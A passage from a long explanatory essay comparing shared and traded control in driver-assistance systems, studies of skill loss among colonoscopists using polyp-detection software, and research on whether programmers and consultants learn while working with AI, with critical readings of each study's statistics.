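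Guidance can also make the driver and the software steer against each other, for example when the software starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Better software could predict what the driver wants, but it will sometimes be wrong. Drivers who find the conflict annoying may switch the system off. In a study of commercial systems by Kidd and colleagues (2017), drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the assistance felt uncomfortable.

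De Winter also objects that guidance encourages speeding. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues (2017), people drove at 113.3 km/h on average with steering guidance and at 105.7 km/h without it. With the same brakes, a car needs about 15% more distance to stop from the higher speed. This drawback isn't specific to blending, because an earlier simulator study found that people also drove faster with adaptive cruise control, which is partitioned. Melman and colleagues prevented the increase by weakening the guidance above a set speed.

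Abbink and De Winter also disagree about how much weight to give crashes. Abbink points out that carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. De Winter answers that we should compare them with the crashes that automation prevents, and that investigators study the failures so engineers can remove the causes. De Winter is right that we can't learn much from a crash count without knowing the distance driven. But removing known causes only prevents repeats of failures that someone has already experienced.

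### A failure in a bend

Abbink's best-known evidence comes from a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues. Ten people drove a winding road with a 50 km/h speed limit, using a sidestick that could push back against their hands. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a bend.

Five of the drivers had been in a fully automated mode that let them take their hands off the stick, and all of them left the road. The other five had strong guidance through the stick but still had to add some force themselves in bends. They all stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

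If the design made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance in only about one in 126 such experiments. The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to other cars and roads, because the drivers used a sidestick instead of a steering wheel and the researchers tested only one kind of failure in one place. Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and advised caution.

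The original paper reports that a warning sound announced the failure. Abbink calls the failure silent, and De Winter describes it as a sensor failure just before a curve, without mentioning the sound. So the experiment provides no evidence that drivers notice an unannounced failure sooner through their hands. It does show that a warning is of little use if it comes when the car is already in the bend, which matters for partitioned control.

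### One second to avoid an obstacle

De Winter relies on a larger direct comparison, *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), in which 48 people aged 20 to 30 steered along the right-hand lane at 60 km/h in a driving simulator. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came from the right and stopped in front of the car, about one second away. The automation then steered left around it.

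The drivers were in three groups of 16:

- **Automation alone:** the driver could feel the automation moving the wheel, but the car ignored the driver's steering until the manoeuvre was over.
- **Strong guidance:** the driver and the motor both steered, and the motor pushed hard.
- **Weak guidance:** the driver and the motor both steered, and the motor pushed about a third as hard.

Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly. In a final run, it failed without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear. These were the collisions:

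| What the automation did | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers could overpower weak guidance more easily than strong guidance. They therefore interfered more when the automation was right, but five of eight were also able to stop it when it swerved for no reason. Strong guidance was little better than automation alone when the automation swerved. Drivers said they recognised the error but could not overcome the motor in time, so noticing the mistake was of little use without enough authority to correct it.

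The differences when the automation did nothing could be due to chance. Still, drivers in the automation-alone group said they had relied on the machine and reacted late or not at all, which is consistent with over-reliance.

De Winter used these results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and swerved into traffic in the other 1%. Under strong guidance, the expected number of collisions is

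990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 46 + 9 = 55

Automation alone would cause 10 collisions, and weak guidance 228. The same calculation works for less reliable automation:

| Emergencies handled correctly | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

Automation alone performs best as long as it fails in fewer than about 27% of emergencies. On these figures, giving the driver some control causes far more collisions than it prevents, unless the automation is very poor.

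The estimate assumes, among other things, that automation alone never crashes when it steers correctly. Researchers can make that true in a simulator by programming a path that always avoids the obstacle, but a real car may be on ice or have too little room. The failure rates come from only eight drivers per group, and three collisions out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. The drivers could not brake, and the instructions told them the automation would always help. Drivers who expect occasional errors might catch more of them.

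The most doubtful assumption in De Winter's calculation is that false swerves can be counted as a share of emergencies. In the experiment, they happened when there was no emergency. A system that monitors the road all the time could swerve falsely at any moment, so the number of false swerves depends on the hours driven.

Suppose the automation handles all 1,000 real emergencies correctly, but also swerves into oncoming traffic F times when there is no emergency. There would then be F collisions with automation alone, 47 + 0.875F with strong guidance, and 227 + 0.375F with weak guidance. Automation alone has the fewest collisions until F reaches about 360, after which weak guidance has the fewest. If a driver meets such an emergency once in 10,000 hours, automation alone is therefore best only if it makes fewer than about one false swerve in 28,000 hours. De Winter's conclusion may well hold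 for a good system, but we can't tell from just its success rate in emergencies. This calculation is also biased against automation, because it assumes that there is always a car in the other lane.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act when a person could not react in time anyway. De Winter calls this removing an inconvenient counterexample. The experiment is a fair test of who should control the wheel during an emergency manoeuvre. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because all the participants had been steering by hand until the obstacle appeared, rather than watching the car drive itself.

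### Faults on both sides

A smaller experiment from the same laboratory comes closer to supervised driving. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) had 11 people drive a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles. In every run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation, so each had to compensate for what the other could not detect.

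The drivers tried three ways of working with the same planning software. Under "autopilot", the car steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, and a second press returned control to the car. Under haptic shared control, both steered throughout, and the driver could easily overpower the motor. Under "active safety", the person drove, and the automation took over with a stronger motor force when it predicted a collision. Autopilot and active safety are both traded control, but the driver starts the switch in autopilot and the automation starts it in active safety.

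| Obstacles hit | Autopilot | Haptic shared control | Active safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could detect the obstacle | 5 of 198 | 1 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Automation missed it | 1 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Driver could not see it | 4 of 66 | 3 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| All obstacles | 10 of 330 | 6 of 330 | 22 of 330 |

People caught nearly all of the automation's misses under both autopilot and haptic shared control, and the difference of one collision between the two is not meaningful. Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions overall, and the paper concludes that it supported the best team performance, but the three designs did not differ significantly in total collisions.

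When the automation missed an obstacle, the car began to move aside slightly earlier under haptic shared control (9.7 m before the obstacle) than under autopilot (8.3 m), a difference of about 0.14 seconds at that speed. This may be because people already holding a live steering wheel don't have to press a button first. The difference hardly matters when drivers have four seconds to react, as these did, but it could matter if they had only one.

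This result looks very different from the one at the bend, where every supervising driver left the road. The autopilot drivers knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every run of about 90 seconds, so they had good reason to watch. They also saw each obstacle 40 m ahead. The two experiments used different machines and tasks, so this explanation is only an inference, but it agrees with the account of over-reliance above. Supervision seems to work when failures are frequent and visible in advance, but few people would want to buy a system that fails so often.

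The 19 collisions under active safety show the opposite problem. When drivers could not see an obstacle, the automation's sudden pull probably seemed like a mistake, and many may have resisted it. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided such collisions in the emergency-steering experiment by disconnecting the driver, but the driver could then no longer stop a false swerve.

### Past a parked car

Petermeijer, the referee in the 2022 debate, describes a direct comparison of the two designs in a real car on a test track. Petermeijer and colleagues used the same control algorithm for both. It guided the car so close to a parked car that most people would want to leave more room.

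When drivers took over under traded control, the automation switched off and they had to steer by hand. Under haptic shared control, they could move the car further out with the automation still on, but they felt the automation pushing back. Drivers preferred haptic shared control in these conditions, though both designs were annoying in some way.

The track test is useful because the automation made a small error, passing a parked car too closely, that many drivers would want to correct without taking over the whole task. But drivers' preferences don't show how quickly they notice a failure, and a parked car is in plain view. The test is therefore better evidence about correcting a machine's mistakes than about noticing them.

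Petermeijer also thinks both opponents chose convenient evidence. Little evidence shows that physical contact keeps a driver's mind on the road, and a driver may hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter's point that human error causes nearly all crashes is also a weak argument for automation. The law holds drivers responsible for controlling the car, so crashes count as driver error in the statistics whenever the vehicle worked as designed.

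Petermeijer proposes choosing the design according to how complex the road is. On a simple road, such as a quiet motorway, traded control should do best because the automation rarely reaches its limits and can warn the driver well in advance. On a moderately complex road, errors come more often and with less warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct them sooner. In the most complex traffic, even guidance becomes unreliable, so the driver should steer alone.

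The amount of warning is probably the more useful part of this idea. Studies of takeovers find that drivers make more mistakes when they have little time than when they have plenty. On a motorway, the car's map may show that the driver will have to take over in a kilometre. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have to deal with the next problem, so Petermeijer recommends shared control there, or traded control with the driver's hands close to the wheel.

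Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis, and none of the experiments above tested it by varying the complexity of the road. The hypothesis also leaves out part of the lumberjack problem. Automation fails less often on a simple road, but drivers are less prepared when it does. Traded control is safe there only if the car can warn the driver well in advance or stop safely by itself, and it can't warn of an error it hasn't detected.

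### How owners use these systems

In ordinary use, people drive for months with systems that seldom fail, which a simulator session can't reproduce. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, has studied how they behave. It uses the term *cooperative steering* for systems whose lane centring stays on when the driver steers within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* covers four systems, which differ in this respect and in whether the driver may let go of the wheel:

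| | Lane centring stays on when the driver steers | Lane centring stops when the driver steers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Tesla Autopilot |
| Hands-free under some conditions | Ford BlueCruise | General Motors Super Cruise |

The table describes the versions that the owners in the study had. A cooperative system blends control whenever the driver steers, while the other two systems trade it.

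In the institute's online survey of 1,260 owners, those with cooperative steering were 40% to 48% less likely to let go of the wheel when driving became stressful, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to step in if they have to switch the system back on afterward, which is often a nuisance.

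This gives Abbink's view some support, but the evidence is indirect. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and people who buy a Ford may drive differently from people who buy a Tesla. Another problem, for Mueller's explanation, is that most owners in all four groups believed their system was cooperative, including those whose system was not. Tesla owners who think lane centring will stay on when they steer have no reason to avoid steering. They may still have learned from experience to leave the wheel alone, without being able to say how the system works.

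This confusion is a safety problem. A driver who correctly nudges a Tesla away from a lorry and expects the lane centring to continue may not notice that it has stopped. This is the loss of mode awareness described earlier.

Evidence from cars on the road is less favourable to blending. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo S90 became disengaged while using Pilot Assist, which De Winter counts as haptic shared control. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were less likely to become disengaged than when driving entirely by hand. Cruise control partitions the job and leaves the steering to the driver. As with the divisions of labour in section 1, engagement may depend on whether the person still has a task that the machine won't do for them. The drivers chose when to use each system, though, and may have saved Pilot Assist for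 easy roads.

Requiring hands on the wheel doesn't solve this either. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* draws on three years of data from volunteers whose cars had this requirement. Software updates improved the cars' lane centring and then their attention reminders. The institute found that drivers soon learned to work around the limits. They may then rest a hand on the wheel only to avoid a reminder, which makes it harder to feel an error.

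IIHS's rating rules for safeguards in partly automated cars call for drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) describes a system that also uses a driver monitor to change the steering mode, and reports that drivers using it in a real vehicle were more attentive and at less risk of leaving the lane. Since the system combines the monitor with shared steering and signals through the wheel, we can't credit the improvement to shared steering alone.

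*IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* reports that the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no sign that partial automation prevents crashes. This finding covers partial automation in general, so it doesn't favour either design. It suggests that the comfort and precision measured in simulators are poor substitutes for crash data.

### Removing the supervising driver

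Driverless taxi services such as Waymo's avoid the problem of supervision because passengers have no duty to watch the road and can sleep. This is partition without a supervisor in the car. Its use on city streets shows that the range of roads suited to partition can change, and Petermeijer expected that range to grow as the technology improved.

But nobody in the car can correct an error that the car fails to detect. How much this matters depends on how many failures a supervising driver would have caught. In the earlier example, the better system failed every 10,000 km and its inattentive driver caught half of the failures. Without that driver, the system would have to fail half as often to be equally safe. If the driver had caught 99% of the failures, it would have to fail a hundredth as often.

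That comparison still overstates the driver's value, because drivers also interfere when the machine is right, which led to 35 collisions in the emergency-steering experiment. A company that removes the driver therefore needs to know how many of the machine's errors its drivers caught and how many collisions they caused by overruling it. It can get the first number from test drives by working out what would have happened without each intervention. The second is harder to measure, because a needless intervention usually causes only a brief swerve or light braking.

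## Do experienced people lose skill when a machine helps them?

People can correct a machine's mistakes, or work when it is off, only if they can still do the task themselves. Bainbridge warned that operators lose this ability when automation takes away their practice. Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a flexible camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them.

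Software can mark possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy, which is a form of blended control. After experienced doctors in Poland started using the software, they found fewer adenomas in colonoscopies done without it than they had before. A later trial in Norway found no clear change.

### What a test of deskilling needs

A test of deskilling has to measure people's unaided performance both before the machine arrives and after a period of use. It also needs a comparison group that works without the machine throughout, because results can change for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients. The machine's effect is the difference between the two changes:

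effect = (after − before, with the machine) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI and in 22% after. Over the same months, the rate at hospitals without AI falls from 28% to 24%. The first group's rate falls by 6 percentage points and the second group's by 4, so the AI accounts for only 2 points of the first group's decline.

Such tests are rare, partly because the comparison group has to do without the machine for so long. A hospital that did not record unaided performance before it installed the software can't measure that baseline later. Switching the software off may also deprive patients of useful help.

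Small losses of skill take many cases to detect. If doctors usually find adenomas in 28% of patients, researchers need about 800 procedures before and 800 after for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 25%, they need about 3,400 before and 3,400 after.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' unaided procedures before and after four Polish centres introduced polyp-marking software at the end of 2021. It covers the three months on either side of the introduction and has no comparison group. Once the software was in place, the date of the examination determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The team left out each centre's first 100 procedures with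 the software available, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

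The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first.

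Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying, or on why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops, as we would expect if those high rates were partly luck.

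Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of 734 patients. This was below their unaided rate before the software arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A comparison group would have helped distinguish these explanations.

If the doctors did get worse, trials of such software may exaggerate its benefit. These trials often compare AI-assisted procedures with unaided ones by doctors who also use the AI. In Poland, that comparison gives an apparent gain from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates are below the 28.4% from before the software arrived.

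### Lost ability or less effort?

We can't tell from a lower detection rate whether doctors had lost the ability to find adenomas or were searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used polyp-detection software, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

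The difference matters for patients because a doctor who has got into the habit of waiting for a mark might search properly again after learning that no marks will appear, while one who no longer recognises a flat, pale adenoma would need practice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". A doctor who can rely on the software to spot polyps may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. This could be a good trade while the software is on, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor has to work without it. The Polish data don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals let doctors lose the ability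 to spot polyps unaided, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off.

In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish team called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better studies to test whether the effect is real.

### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without polyp-marking software, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

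The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. None of these differences was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but their unaided rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their rate before they had it.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

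| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Second unaided measurement | On days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
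| Detection rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio (95% range) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a detection after exposure by the odds before it, so 1 means no change.

The timing may matter most, because the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the software. This would fit the idea that the Polish doctors were searching less carefully rather than losing ability.

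A brief loss would also be hard to see in the Norwegian averages. The experienced doctors did about 174 procedures each in the last phase. If a doctor's detection rate had halved for the first ten of these and then recovered, the average would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the software less, and people who mostly ignore a machine are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

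The choice of outcome could matter too. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If doctors had become worse only at finding small adenomas, we would expect the Polish measure to drop and the Norwegian one to change little. Such a loss would be less serious for patients, because very small polyps rarely become dangerous. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per procedure.

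The Norwegian study had no comparison group either, and its mix of patients also changed. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who came for a follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Follow-up patients are much more likely to have polyps. By a rough calculation, changes in patients' reasons for coming would explain about half of the small drop from 28.3% to 27.2%.

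### What each study can rule out

The drop in the Polish study is unlikely to be chance alone, but causes other than AI could explain it. The low end of the Norwegian trial's range is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A lasting loss of more than about 5 percentage points is therefore unlikely for the trial's six experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

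If we treat the procedures as independent, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a fall of 6 points among the experienced doctors, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a fall of 2 points. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better. The largest drop, from 36.1% to 28.5%, could still be due to chance.

The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, because an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 lies within both ranges. Starting from 28%, this would mean a fall to between 23% and 26%. The true effects could also differ, since one team tested doctors who were still using AI and the other tested doctors who had stopped.

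### Three years in Japan

In a longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre that had installed polyp-marking software in half of its examination rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Detection without the software did not decline over three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand continued to improve in unaided procedures, while the others showed no significant change.

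This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but doctors could also have improved through experience over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software. Okumura and colleagues compared procedures with and without the software, but did not compare doctors who had used it with doctors who never had. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the software.

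*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different concern, that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. It points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software, with the rate of invasive cancer more than twice as high.

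The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for. But if the letter is right, the share of patients with any adenoma is a poor measure of skill. That share could stay steady even if doctors missed more of the dangerous adenomas, as long as they found many tiny ones. The Norwegian trial partly avoids this problem by counting only larger polyps.

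Sánchez's review classed the Polish result as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect, and was right to be cautious. The Norwegian and Japanese results give further reason to doubt a large and lasting loss of skill, but they don't show that doctors keep all their skill while they use the software.

### Skills left unused

The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about partitioned control, because the doctors kept searching for polyps even when the software was on. Under partition, people may stop doing part of the job. The closest evidence comes from older research on skills that people had not practised for some time.

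In Ammons and colleagues' model-plane experiment, people who had not practiced for a year or two regained their skill within about 15 minutes. This is encouraging for steering, which also involves continuously correcting small errors. But the 300 participants were beginners with only one or eight hours of practice, and they stopped completely, while most people with partly automated cars still do some of the driving.

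De Winter and colleagues cite a review by Adams (1987) to support the view that people forget step-by-step procedures more readily than continuous tracking skills. A pilot who takes over from the automation has to hold the aircraft level, which is a tracking task, and switch systems on and off in the right order, which is a procedure. Fifteen minutes of flying might not bring back a forgotten step.

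Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar contrast when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out the next navigational step. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The study has no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

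The comparison between short-haul and long-haul pilots has the same weakness. Long-haul pilots may have forgotten how to fly by hand, or they may never have practised it as much. De Winter and colleagues also mention interviews in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they had to drive manually again. This is evidence about their confidence, but they could still have driven well.

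Although the evidence was limited, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines in 2017 to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allowed, including, at least periodically, for whole departures and arrivals.

How much practice people lose depends on how the designer divides the work. A car that does all the steering on motorways leaves the driver with no steering practice there. A radiologist who shares a caseload with software still reads some scans from start to finish, and so keeps using the whole skill. But if the software takes most of the normal scans, the radiologist may see too few to stay good at recognising them. This is an inference from how the work is divided, since the radiology studies in section 4 did not test for lost skill.

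### Guidance can hinder learning

Blended control keeps people involved in the task, but research on how people learn movements gives a reason to doubt that this protects their skill. According to the *guidance hypothesis*, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, frequent feedback helps people during practice but can make them dependent on it, so they do worse when it is gone.

The original hypothesis was about feedback on a person's performance. Winstein and colleagues (1994) also tested physical guidance and found that people who had practised an arm movement with frequent guidance did worse later without it.

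One explanation is that guidance prevents the errors people would otherwise learn from. Another is that people learn to move with the guidance, which is a slightly different task from moving alone. Suppose a bend requires 3 newton metres of torque on the steering wheel. The lane-keeping motor supplies 1, and the driver gets used to supplying the other 2. If the motor is off, the same effort is a third too little, and the car runs wide until the driver corrects it.

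The guidance hypothesis is about learning, and experienced people have already learned the task, so applying it to skill loss is an inference. The strength of the guidance should also matter, because a light pull on the steering wheel leaves the driver most of the work, while a strong one can leave the driver little to do.

Doctors might come to depend on the marks in a colonoscopy video in a similar way, even though the marks exert no force. In a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors may look for the marks instead of polyps. The drop in Poland fits this idea. The Norwegian result supports it less, because dependence should have shown up when the experienced doctors stopped using the software, unless they had hardly relied on it or recovered quickly.

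It is unclear whether partitioned or blended control better protects the skill of experienced people. No published long-term study appears to have randomly assigned them to one or the other and then tested them without the machine's help.

A hospital network could run such a trial with radiologists. One group would read every scan with AI advice, a second would read, without advice, only the scans the software leaves to them, and a third would work without AI. After a year, everyone would read the same set of scans unaided. The researchers would score the first few scans separately to distinguish a loss of skill that disappears with a little practice from one that lasts.

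## Do people still learn new skills while working with AI?

Beginners have little skill to lose, but they risk never developing it, and good results with AI can hide this. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for instance, the less experienced doctors did clearly better only while the software was on.

*Aided performance* is how well a person does with AI's help, while *learning* is the change in how well they do without it. Suppose two trainees can each solve 40% of a set of problems without help. The first practises with AI, solving 80% during practice and 45% alone afterwards. The second practises alone, solving 50% during practice and 60% afterwards. The first trainee does better during practice but gains only 5 percentage points in unaided performance, compared with the second's 20.

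*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, students with access to a standard ChatGPT interface had practice grades 48% higher, but scored 17% lower on exams taken without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades.

### Learning an unfamiliar Python library

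In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All of them used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a file to load. They had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and fetching records and handling the missing ones.

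All the programmers had the instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts behind Trio. They knew in advance that there would be a quiz, but the instructions told them to work as fast as possible.

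The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be due to chance. All 26 people with AI completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the other group's average as 67%, a difference of 17 percentage points, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would be unlikely if AI had no effect on learning (p = 0.01).

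The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people who had to fix them also had to learn how it works. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this extra practice explains the gap, though they had not planned to compare question types. If they are right, AI reduced programmers' practice at debugging, a skill they need for checking AI-written code.

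In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An online study without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI because some people in its comparison group have used AI too.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we can't tell whether the gap would last. A programmer who needed Trio every day might soon catch up. The participants also received a flat fee and didn't need the library for a job, so they had little reason to learn it.

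### Delegating or asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
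| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

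But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

A rough calculation shows how much the programmers' prior skill could matter. The reported effect size implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Among programmers without AI, the higher-scoring half would therefore average about 82% and the lower-scoring half about 48%. If the twelve high scorers in the AI group were its twelve best programmers, AI lowered their scores by about 13 points (82 − 69) and the others' scores by about 15 (48 − 33), so asking for explanations protected hardly anyone. If the two halves of the AI group were equally good to begin with, AI lowered the low scorers' results by about 32 points and didn't lower the high scorers' results at all.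 We can't tell from the six groups which of these is closer to the truth.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

A larger study found a similar split among management consultants. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe how 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the same business problem. According to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, each received interview notes and data on three brands of a fictional company and wrote a memo to its CEO, recommending one brand for investment. Nobody told them how to use the AI. They worked in three ways:

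| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Way of working | Continuous exchange with the AI at every stage | Own analysis, with AI for selected parts | Handed the whole task to the AI |
| Design | Blended | Divided | Divided |
| Accuracy of the recommendation | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | High | High | Lower |
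| Reported skill gain | Working with AI | Business analysis | None |

Centaurs and self-automators both divided the work with the AI, but with opposite results. The difference seems to come from which part they kept, since centaurs kept the analysis while self-automators kept little more than the copying and pasting. In *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one centaur asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them accepted the result without changing a word.

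The cyborgs broke the task into steps, argued with the AI and asked it to check its work. This taught them how to use the AI better, but Walsh reports that they gained little knowledge of the business problem. Asking for checks also did not always catch errors, because the AI sometimes defended a wrong answer so confidently that they believed it.

These results don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate or teaches them more. Only about 34 of the consultants were centaurs, and people who trust their own analysis may be more likely both to do the analysis themselves and to get it right. The evidence on skill is even weaker, because Candelon and colleagues describe records of the consultants' exchanges with the AI and interviews afterwards, but no later test without AI.

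The accuracy ranking may also depend on the AI model. GPT-4 sometimes recommended the wrong brand, which favoured people who did their own analysis. A newer model might choose correctly more often. Self-automators would then lose less accuracy, or none, but they would still get no practice in analysing a business.

### Logic puzzles with a price on help

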